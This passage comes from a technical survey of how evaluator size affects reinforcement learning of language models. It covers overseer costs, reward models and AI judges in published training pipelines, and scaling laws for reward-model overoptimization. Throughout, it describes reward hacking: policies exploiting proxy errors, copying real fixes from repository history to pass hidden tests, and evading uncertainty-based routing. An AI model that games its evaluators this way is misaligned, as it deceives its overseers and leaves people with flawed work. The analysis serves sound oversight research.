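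*BOND*, a method for training language models, combines the two approaches. Best-of-n sampling takes n times as much compute as writing one answer, and *BOND* trains a policy to reach similar quality with a single sample. The slow system is the policy plus a reward model that selects one of its n answers, and the fast policy learns to match its output. Because the policy imitates answers that a reward model selected, it can still learn that model's mistakes.

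### Whether the method could compete

A developer who pays for an expensive overseer has to compete with others who use a cheap reward function. Someone in the forum discussion asked Christiano why that wouldn't make his method uncompetitive. He replied that the cost is acceptable only if there are few enough evaluations. If the overseer costs ten times as much as the policy, it should evaluate fewer than one action in ten during training. He added that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well it works.

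If the overseer judges a fraction f of the agent's actions during training, and each judgement takes k times as much compute as an action, then judging takes f × k times as much compute as acting. With k = 100 and f = 1%, the two take the same amount. Training the policy on an action takes about three times as much compute as producing it, so if the policy trains on every action, the overseer adds only 25% to the total.

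| Calls per judgement (k) | Share judged (f) | Added cost per action (f × k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,600 | 1% | 16 |
| 1,600 | 0.0625% | 1 |

The questioner also worried that a complex overseer could put its agent at a disadvantage. An agent trained on a simple reward might learn an accurate internal model of it and use that model to test many candidate actions. An agent trained on a much more complex reward would need more of its capacity to model the overseer, and each test would take more computation, so it could consider fewer candidates and might perform worse than the first agent. Checking fewer actions during training would not help, because the agent would still have to learn the complex reward.

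Safe distillation could also be expensive. Developers who use only training methods they can trust may build weaker systems than those who use any method available. One commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post gave a project using safe distillation a 5% chance of reaching general AI in at most twice the time an unrestricted project would take, and a 30% chance of doing so in at most ten times the time. Another comment quotes a more hopeful estimate Christiano made in 2017, of perhaps as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as capable as the best of their kind. Both estimates are personal guesses, and neither isolates the cost of the overseer. To meet the f × k condition, developers would have to train agents well with few judgements.

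### Judging only some of the actions

*Semi-supervised reinforcement learning* trains an agent to do well in all situations when the reward is available in only some of them. Christiano hoped it would let a human work out rewards for a fast agent case by case. Signals that are easier to obtain, such as partial credit for promising behavior, would serve as hints about the real reward without replacing it.

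The simplest approach is to judge a random fraction f of the agent's actions and scale up their rewards to compensate. Each judged action with overseer score r gets a reward of r/f, and every other action gets zero. The average reward is still f × r/f = r, but the rewards become very noisy. With r = 1 and f = 1%, one action in a hundred gets a reward of 100 and the others get nothing, which gives a variance of 99. The agent would need far more experience to learn from such a signal, so the developer would spend less on judging but more on running the agent.

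Random checks can also miss rare behavior. If an agent produces a particular kind of bad action 50 times and training checks 1% of actions, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. This may be tolerable for a common flaw in writing style, which will come up thousands of times, but it's more serious for an action that does great harm the first time.

### Training a model to predict the overseer

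Most developers who want to use fewer judgements train a reward model on the ones they collect, and that model then scores everything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) showed that in simulated robotics and Atari games, between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough to learn most of the tasks without access to the real reward. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

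The same method works in principle when the judge is an amplified overseer. If the predictor uses s times as much compute as an action, the added compute per action becomes f × k + s, measured in multiples of the action's own compute. For a reward model that reads the answer once, s is about equal to the reward model's size divided by the policy's. With k = 100, f = 0.1% and a predictor as large as the policy, the total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and the predictor accounts for over 90% of it. A predictor a tenth of that size would reduce the total to 0.2. Shrinking the predictor saves a larger share of the added compute when the overseer judges fewer actions.

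That saving means the policy trains against a weaker evaluator. Between checks, the predictor supplies every reward, and the policy can exploit its errors, even those the overseer would have caught at once. The overseer affects those rewards only through the labels used to train the predictor. A scheme that began with an overseer 100 times as expensive as the agent can therefore end up training the agent against a predictor a tenth of the agent's size. How much the policy overoptimizes depends on how well the predictor reproduces the overseer's judgement, particularly on the unusual outputs that training brings out.

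In principle, the developer can use the occasional checks to correct the predictor's average error. Each action gets the predicted score p. With probability f, the overseer also judges the action and gives it a score r, and training then adds (r − p)/f to the reward. The average reward is p + f × (r − p)/f = r, however bad the predictor is. Suppose the predictor gives 0.9 to an action that the overseer would score 0.2, and f = 1%. If training only replaced the predicted score with the overseer's on checked actions, the average reward would be 0.893, so the checks would make almost no difference. With the correction, the reward is 0.9 when the action is unchecked and −69.1 when it is checked, which averages to 0.2.

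However, a single reward of −69.1 could destabilize training, and limiting its size would bring back some of the bias. The correction also has no effect until a check happens to fall on the faulty action. Because the correction turns the predictor's errors into noise, a more accurate predictor still makes training faster and steadier. The usual alternative is to collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs and retrain the predictor, as Stiennon and colleagues could do in their summarization loop.

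### Asking a strong judge when the reward model is uncertain

A system can send its larger judge the cases its smaller evaluator is most likely to get wrong, instead of a random sample. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this during training, motivated by a large gap in accuracy. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator can detect subtle differences in content despite misleading differences in style. A leading reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the better answer there 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons in writing before it judges, reached 78.9%, but using it for every comparison would slow training severely.

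The reward model estimates the difference in quality between two answers to the same prompt, because individual scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions about which answer people prefer. Two equally good models can therefore assign very different scores, and this disagreement doesn't show that either is uncertain. Differences avoid this problem because the added points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

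The method separates two reasons for doubt. People may disagree about which answer is better, in which case a stronger judge can't settle the matter. Or the model may have seen too few similar examples, and then a stronger judge may help. To measure the second kind, Xu and colleagues replaced the model's final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. If φ is the layer's representation of a pair of answers, the uncertainty is

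u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ),

where Σ summarizes which directions the training data left poorly covered and λ sets how strongly this counts. For a pair well within the training data, u is close to 1. The model divides its raw estimate of the difference by u, so unfamiliar pairs also get more cautious predictions. All this takes a single pass through one model, while some other methods need several models or repeated runs.

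If u is above a threshold, the system sends the pair to the strong judge, which picks the better answer or declares a tie. Otherwise, it uses the reward model's estimate. The training algorithm then scores each answer by its average lead over the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose there are three answers. The reward model puts the first ahead of the second by 1 point, with u below the threshold, but u is above the threshold for the first and third. The judge picks the third, and the system records a deficit of, say, 2 points for the first. The first answer's average lead is then (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and training makes it less likely. A group of eight answers has 28 pairs, so sending one pair in ten to the judge would require about three long verdicts instead of 28.

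The reward model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty, and uncertainty was higher on two outside benchmarks than on data like its training set. For the same number of judge calls, sending the uncertain pairs to the judge gave more accurate comparisons than sending random ones, and the trained policy performed better. In the cost formula, f and k stay the same, but each judgement improves the results more. The method assumes that the judge is right when called, but DeepSeek-R1 still got about a fifth of the hard RM-Bench pairs wrong.

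*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects this kind of arrangement to be common, with AI judges that are often weaker and cheaper than the systems they oversee. These judges must therefore recognize when to ask for further guidance, whereas an amplified overseer has to reach a reliable verdict itself. The paper notes that a judge trained with a suitable loss, such as the standard classification loss, gives well-calibrated probabilities on data like its training data. General-purpose language models used as judges lack this guarantee and are often poor at reporting their uncertainty.

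Training can undermine calibration even if the reward model starts out well calibrated. The policy gains most from answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model is uncertain about such an answer, the system sends it to the strong judge and the policy gains little. If the reward model is confident, the answer keeps its undeserved reward. Training therefore favours the errors that routing misses. A low rate of judge calls late in training could mean either that the reward model has become reliable or that the policy has learned to produce answers that the reward model confidently overrates. A developer could tell the two apart by also sending the judge a small random sample of the confident cases, at an extra cost of k each.

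## How large the evaluators are in actual training pipelines

The pipelines in developers' technical reports are simpler than these oversight proposals. They rarely pair an evaluator that is cheap to run with a more expensive one, and the evaluator is usually about as large as the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, one of the earliest of these pipelines, is the clearest exception. Its reward model had about a thirtieth as many parameters as its policy.

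### Three early assistants

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text, to follow instructions. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings. The reward models all had 6 billion parameters (6B), while the largest policy had 175B. In its summarization project two years earlier, OpenAI had used a reward model as large as the policy.

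*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives two reasons for using a 6B reward model instead of a 175B one. The smaller model saved a lot of compute, and training a 175B reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a value function. The value function is a separate network that PPO uses to predict how much reward an answer will earn. OpenAI initialized it from the reward model, so it had 6B parameters too.

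This second use explains why the saving was large, even though a reward model that only reads answers is fairly cheap. Per token, a policy with N parameters takes about 2N operations to write and 6N to update. A value function of the same size takes another 8N, and the reward model and reference model take 2N each. With all four networks at 175B, that comes to 20N, or 3.5 trillion operations per token. Shrinking the reward model and value function to 6B reduces the total to 1.81 trillion, a saving of 48%. Only a fifth of that saving comes from the reward model. (The estimate leaves out the ordinary text prediction that OpenAI mixed into the training.)

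A larger reward model might not have predicted people's choices between ordinary answers much better. In a test with several groups of labelers, the reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But most of the comparisons were between answers from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on the answers that training later made more common. OpenAI added a KL penalty to limit overoptimization.

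Training against the small evaluator still produced a much better assistant. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But without a run against a larger reward model, we can't tell how much better the policy might have been with one.

Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. To test how easily policies exploit their reward models, Anthropic trained two sets of policies. In one, every policy trained against the same 52B reward model, which was 4,000 times as large as the smallest policy. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

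Nearly all the comparisons used to train the large evaluator came from 52B models, whose writing looked quite different from that of much smaller models. Anthropic thinks this mismatch probably caused some of the instability it saw when training the small policies. Even so, policies more than fifty times smaller than the evaluator improved.

*Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, and kept the same architecture apart from the final layer, so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. Meta feared that a reward model without this knowledge might favour hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. For example, a reward model that can't recognize a wrong date may prefer a confident answer containing it to an admission of ignorance.

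Making the evaluator as large as the policy does not remove this problem. Anthropic wrote a test in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing. The other gives a detailed explanation but says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the second answer. This may be partly because people wrote both answers, while the reward models were trained only on text written by language models.

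Meta also found that larger reward models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and that accuracy was still improving after more than a million comparisons. It expected such gains to improve the chat model too, other things being equal. But training on the right preferences mattered as well as general ability. On Meta's own helpfulness test, its helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 prompted as a judge. Unlike GPT-4, the reward model had been trained on the same kind of data as the test.

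Meta used the matched evaluator directly on only some of its models. One of its methods, *rejection sampling*, trains the policy to imitate the answers selected by best-of-n sampling. Meta did this only with the 70B model, then trained the smaller chat models on that model's selected answers, so the smaller models' own answers were not scored at that stage.

### Judges built from the policy

Developers' reports from 2026 describe judges that write out their verdicts and are often built from the same model as the policy. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, has gone furthest in using one model for both roles. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two sparse models: Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and Flash, with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for both.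 On tasks that are hard to check automatically, the policy uses rubrics to judge its own answers, and reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and to judge.

DeepSeek says that using the policy as its own judge makes the scores very robust, because the judge can draw on the policy's reasoning ability, and that the judge needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The company gives no measurements with this explanation, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from the judge's size, its written reasoning or the joint training. Using one model for both roles also saves memory, because the pipeline doesn't have to hold a second large model.

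A policy that judges its own answers meets Meta's aim of an evaluator that has the policy's knowledge, but this evaluator has no additional knowledge. If the network has learned a false date, it may write that date in an answer and then grade it as correct. It can catch such an error only if reasoning about the answer, or a criterion in the rubric, reveals it.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used a form of self-judgement in its Kimi K2 model, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the next version extends it. Generative reward models now judge the model's work in several roles, including chat assistant, coding agent and search agent. They supplement automatic checks with finer judgements, such as whether an answer has the right amount of detail or a generated web page looks good. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks to prevent the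 policy from hacking the reward by satisfying one fixed set of preferences. The report's description of these judges covers their criteria but not their size.

Moonshot says that the older Kimi K2 checks K2.5's answers when K2.5 trains on artificially generated visual puzzles. Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to train a late checkpoint of K2, which has about 1T parameters, and adding a comparatively small network for processing images. The policy and verifier are therefore nearly the same size. K2 can't process images, so it presumably compares K2.5's answer with a written solution, which is much easier than solving the puzzle from the image.

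A developer can avoid training a new judge by reusing an earlier model, but the judge will be smaller than the policy if the new model is larger than the earlier one. NVIDIA's page *kimi k3* (2026) lists Moonshot's newer model at 2.8T parameters, 104B of them active. If Moonshot used K2 to judge that model, the judge would have about 0.36 times as many total parameters as the policy.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built a judge as large as the policy because smaller judges had failed. While training its chat models, NVIDIA had observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was "smaller or less capable". Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict helped, but many failures remained. The new judge started from the Ultra model as it was before reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA also gave it more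 training data.

The judge reads a conversation and two possible replies, then scores each reply and ranks the pair. Developers can supply principles for it to apply, such as a preference for shorter replies. If there are several, it assesses the pair under each one before giving an overall judgement, and only the overall judgement becomes a reward. NVIDIA values this flexibility because it trains the chat model in several rounds, looks for weaknesses after each one, and can then change the principles without retraining the judge.

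NVIDIA's account is the most direct statement by a developer that small evaluators cause problems for large policies, but it does not establish the cause. The phrase "smaller or less capable" covers both size and skill, and the new judge had more data as well as more parameters. A small policy that trained for long enough might also have exploited a weak judge.

### Training without a judge

For many tasks, developers need no evaluator model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only prompts with answers that a program could check unambiguously. The developers chose these prompts to avoid needing a reward model, whose noise might have outweighed the useful part of the training signal. This kept a judge's mistakes out of the training signal but limited this stage to tasks with checkable answers.

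Most of the larger pipelines mix both approaches. DeepSeek uses rules or test cases where answers are easy to verify and has the policy judge its own outputs for the rest. Moonshot does much the same, using rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks that have verifiable solutions.

Such rewards can give partial credit. When Kimi K2.5 outlines an object in an image, the reward is the area where its outline overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. If each outline encloses 100 square units and they overlap on 50, they cover 150 in total, so the reward is 50/150, or one third. For reading text in an image, the reward depends on how many characters would have to change to make the answer correct. For counting, it depends on how far the answer is from the right number.

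NVIDIA checks many of Ultra's skills in similar ways. To train software engineering, it has the model change a code repository and then runs hidden tests, which give a reward of either 1 or 0. To train resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, it checks whether the model made the harmful call those instructions specified. A program can do this from the record of tool calls, without judging the model's reply.

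A policy can exploit these checks too, but a larger evaluator would not necessarily help. In NVIDIA's software tasks, a repository's later history could contain the real fix, and a model that copied it would pass every hidden test. NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked commands that could download it again.

Language models also help check answers when an answer key exists. To prepare training examples for one of the models used in building Ultra, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve 95,164 maths problems, then used gpt-oss-120b to compare each solution with the reference answer. The judge has about 120B parameters, 7.5% as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It only had to decide whether two answers matched, so it didn't need to be able to solve the problems. NVIDIA used its verdicts only to filter the examples that the model being trained would imitate, not as rewards.

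### Teachers that score every token

DeepSeek and NVIDIA both finish training with a different kind of evaluator, a set of specialist models. Each developer first trains more than ten specialists in areas such as maths or coding, then trains a single student model to combine their skills. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject scores every token. This is a form of distillation in which the student learns from its own answers instead of copying the specialists'.

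In NVIDIA's version, a token's score is log p_T − log p_S, where p_T and p_S are the probabilities the teacher and student assigned to the token. If the teacher assigned 40% and the student 20%, the score is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead assigned 5%, the score is about −1.39.

The student has less opportunity to exploit this evaluator than it would an ordinary reward model. Averaged over the student's possible next tokens, the score is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, which reaches its maximum of zero only when the two agree exactly. The student can still pick up the teacher's faults, including any tricks the teacher learned from its own evaluator. For example, Ultra's chat teacher trained against the policy-sized judge, so mistakes in that judge's scores can reach the final model through the teacher.

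NVIDIA's teachers are specialized versions of Ultra, so the size ratio is 1. They are usually better than the student in their own subjects, but an equally large and more skilled evaluator can still give poor guidance on unfamiliar work. NVIDIA found this when a teacher and student had learned from different examples and solved problems in different ways. It then briefly trained the student on the teacher's kind of examples before distillation. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the student started at 31.0 and reached 33.0 with distillation alone and 44.4 with the added preparation. The teacher scored 51.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the preparation made almost no difference.

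The NVIDIA result resembles Anthropic's trouble with small policies, because in both cases the evaluator had little training on the kind of text the policy wrote. But the preparation also trained the student directly, so some of the gain may have come from the examples themselves.

Large teachers are hard to run mainly because they need so much memory. A model with 1.6T parameters takes up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, and ten of them would take 8 terabytes. DeepSeek's system keeps the teachers in central storage and loads them in turn. It also compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, because using only the token the student wrote gave noisy results and often made training unstable. Storing all those probabilities would take too much space, so the system saves the teacher's final internal state and recalculates the probabilities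 from it when needed.

### How far "the same size or smaller" holds

The table brings together the evaluators whose size, or relation to the policy, the developers describe.

| Model and date | Policy | Evaluator | Size ratio | Kind of evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 175B | 6B | 0.034 | Reward model |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 52B | 52B | 1 | Reward model |
| Anthropic's smaller policies, 2022 | From 13 million | 52B, or matched to the policy | Up to 4,000, or 1 | Reward model |
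| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 70B | Two models built from chat checkpoints | About 1 each, if built from the 70B model | Reward models |
| Kimi K2.5, visual puzzles, February 2026 | About 1T total | Kimi K2, about 1T total | About 1 | AI judge |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6T total, 49B active | The policy itself | 1 | Generative reward model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | 284B total, 13B active | The policy itself | 1 | Generative reward model |
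| Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat teacher, June 2026 | Ultra | Judge trained from Ultra | 1 | Generative reward model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra's final stage, June 2026 | Ultra | Specialized versions of Ultra | 1 | Teachers scoring each token |

In every one of these pipelines, the evaluator is the same size as the largest policy or smaller, and the same size is by far the more common case. Only InstructGPT had a much smaller evaluator. Its developers cited cost and stability, but didn't claim that a small reward model judged better. Stability mattered partly because the reward model also served as the value function. DeepSeek and NVIDIA use GRPO, which needs no value function, so that reason no longer applies to their judges.

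Evaluators larger than the policy appear only where the policy is one of a developer's smaller models, as in Anthropic's experiment. A developer's main policy is often its largest model, so the developer would have to train an even larger one to evaluate it, and would probably rather release that model as the product. For a small policy, the developer already has a larger model that can serve as the evaluator. But developers can also train the small model to imitate the large model's answers, as Meta did, and then the small model's own answers need fewer judgements.

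These cases are too few to show what is typical across the industry. The developers of the 2026 models in the table publish detailed accounts of their training, and developers that don't may train their models differently. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the sizes of both policy and evaluator in 2022, but those figures are too old to indicate the sizes they use now. Even detailed reports are sometimes incomplete, as with Moonshot's general-purpose judges, so a pipeline may contain small evaluators that the table omits.

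### Compute per judgement

An evaluator the same size as its policy can use more compute to judge an answer than the policy used to write it. Evaluators also used more compute than policies in Anthropic's runs with a 52B reward model and smaller policies. For a policy of about 13B parameters, scoring an answer took roughly four times as much compute as writing it.

Scoring answers may also have taken more compute than writing them when Llama 2 was trained. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model had difficulty with both. If each was as large as the policy and both scored every answer, scoring took twice as much compute as writing.

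For the judges of 2026, how much compute judging takes relative to writing depends on how much the policy writes before it answers. The earlier example had a 200-token prompt, a 1,000-token answer and a verdict with 3,000 tokens of reasoning. If the judge has as many active parameters as the policy, one verdict takes 3.5 times as much compute as writing the answer. But if the policy first reasons for 20,000 tokens and the judge reads only the final answer, judging takes about a fifth as much compute as writing. DeepSeek says its judge evaluates the policy's trajectories, which suggests that it reads more than the final answer, at least for agent tasks.

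NVIDIA's judge reads two replies at a time, so its compute also depends on the number of comparisons. In NVIDIA's general reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. If the chat judge worked with groups of that size, comparing every pair would take 120 verdicts, while comparing each answer with only the next one in a ring would take 16. The table shows the judge's compute as a multiple of the policy's, again assuming 1,000-token answers and 3,000-token verdicts.

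| Comparisons among 16 answers | No reasoning by the policy | 20,000 tokens of reasoning that the judge doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| 16, in a ring | 4.3 | 0.25 |
| 120, every pair | 32.5 | 1.8 |

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *DeepSeek-V4* describe how their judges work but don't give the typical length of a verdict, so these multiples are illustrations, not estimates of either developer's compute use. The multiples suggest that a judge the size of the policy can easily use more compute than the policy on short chat replies, but can use less when the policy reasons at length.

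Even the larger multiples are smaller than Christiano had in mind for an amplified overseer. A judge the same size as the policy would have to write nearly 119,000 tokens about a 1,000-token answer to use 100 times as much compute as the policy used to write it.

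## Learned reward models: how overoptimization changes with their size

Technical reports show which reward model sizes developers chose, but rarely how a different size would have affected the policy. Measuring that effect requires training the same policy against reward models of many sizes and judging every result by the same standard. Gao and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2022, and later studies of overoptimization still use their design and formulas.

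### One policy, many reward models

The experiment copied InstructGPT's training. It used the same kind of prompts, GPT-3 models already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold evaluator. The policy generated pairs of answers to each prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The team trained the proxies on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

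The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and the policy had 1.2 billion, so the proxies ranged from 1/400 to 2.5 times the policy's size. The team left out two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance. They optimized the policy against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. The gold model then scored the results. To make the scores comparable, the team shifted them so that the starting policy's average was 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

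One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters chose from 10 of the policy's answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, although most people would probably call the sponge the right answer. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and clear trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

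### Two laws and their peaks

On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d = √KL as the distance, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The team fitted the constants α and β to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises early, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

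Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 samples. If β falls to 0.20, the peak moves to d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and its height rises from 1 to 1.25. The better proxy can use nearly ten times as many samples before the gold score peaks, but that peak is only a quarter higher.

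For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the height is βd. Because β is inside an exponential, a small change in β moves the peak a long way. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 throughout.

| Distance d | KL in nats | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
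| 3 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 4.3 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 20.1 | 403 | 5.0 (peak) | 2.0 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 4.7 | 0 |

Raising β from 0.25 to 0.30 halves the distance at which the policy peaks and lowers the peak from 5.0 to 3.1. If a developer trained against the worse proxy for as long as was best for the better one, the policy would end up at 2.0. With still more training, it would be no better than when it started.

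The evidence for the best-of-n law is stronger, because Gao and colleagues tested it on data they collected after choosing the formula. They chose it using runs of up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without this flaw, but those formulas extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

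### What a larger reward model changes

With reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for proxies of every size, and only β changed. It fell smoothly, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameter count. With best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size. Larger proxies therefore gave policies that peaked later and higher, and the team could use the trend to predict the peak for a given size.

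If α is the same for all sizes, a small reward model does little harm when training is light. The difference in score between two proxies at distance d is the difference in β times d log d. This is zero at d = 1, and in the table it is about 8% of the score at d = 3 and 28% at d = 10.3. A short run could therefore make a small evaluator look as good as a large one, even if the small one would do much worse in a longer run.

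Gao and colleagues explain the two constants with a classification of the ways a measure can fail once people optimize it. The mildest is noise, which they link to α. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random error, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing answers whose errors happen to be high. When the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that the proxy scores 2 points above average can be expected to have a gold score only 1 point above average. If the error's variance were a third of the gold score's, the expected gold score would be 1.5 points above average. This noise makes the policy improve more slowly than its proxy score suggests, but it never makes the gold score fall.

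A fall in the gold score needs another explanation, and the team thinks the main one is that training moves the policy away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. For example, if a proxy rewards length, its training data may have contained no answers long enough to show where extra length stops helping. The team attributes β mostly to such failures, so it interprets the decrease in β with reward model size as a smooth gain in robustness, meaning that a larger model's scores stay useful further from its training data. This is an interpretation of a fitted constant, since the experiment didn't examine which errors the policies exploited.

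A KL penalty did not make up for a weak evaluator in these runs. In a separate test with a policy and reward model of 1.2B parameters each, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. Like early stopping, the penalty kept the policy from going past the peak gold score but didn't raise the peak. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

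The gold model also makes the problem easier than it would be with people. It labels every comparison consistently, while human labellers often disagree. It belongs to the same model family as the proxies, so they may share mistakes, and shared mistakes wouldn't show up in the results. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in extending the laws to systems that could.

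### More comparisons instead of more parameters

With the proxy reward model held at 12 million parameters, training it on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on unseen comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons took the same number of training steps as those four passes but reduced the loss to 0.655. The proxies therefore needed new examples rather than more training on the same ones. Above the 2,000 threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data, but they needed almost as many comparisons as smaller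 ones to reach the point where they began improving. This last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the team thought it might be a quirk of the set-up.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would be equally robust, even if one was large and trained on little data and the other was small and trained on plenty. They found weak evidence for this. If they are right, parameters matter because they make the evaluator more accurate, and a developer could use more data instead of some of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* studies combining several reward models as another substitute for parameters.

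### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Gao and colleagues also used their law to predict how much it would help to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Multiplying by k gives

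R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k compared with a single run of the same length. With α = 1, β = 0.30 and d = 10.3, four rounds would add 4.3, raising the total from 3.1 to 7.4. With β = 0.25, they would add 3.6, raising it from 4.3 to 7.9. The worse proxy (β = 0.30) gains more, so the gap between the two shrinks from 1.2 to 0.5. Frequent retraining could offset part of the disadvantage of a small reward model, but it requires fresh human labels.

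The assumptions can't hold indefinitely, though, because the formula implies that every round would contribute as much as the first. With k rounds, the policy could go k times as far before it peaks, and the peak would be k times as high. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds, but they left testing this to others.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Retraining helped a good deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

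The most reliable version trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state every time. Some of its advantage came from having more data. But proxies trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first round's proxy, so fresh data helped even when the amount of data didn't increase.

Because the policy restarts each round, distances don't accumulate across rounds, so this version does not follow Gao and colleagues' assumptions. A version closer to those assumptions continued each round from the previous round's policy, and it did worst. Its policies overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This version was not a clean test of the formula either, because each round ran for 6,000 steps, long enough to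 pass the peak, whereas the formula divides one run into short stages. The result still suggests that a developer has to retrain the evaluator before the policy overoptimizes, because a better evaluator may not be able to repair the policy afterwards.

With retraining, the 160-million-parameter proxies still consistently led to higher gold scores than the 70-million ones. Wolf and colleagues also found that methods that continued partly from the previous policy benefited more from the larger proxies, perhaps because these proxies did less damage in the early rounds.

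### A law for data and distance together

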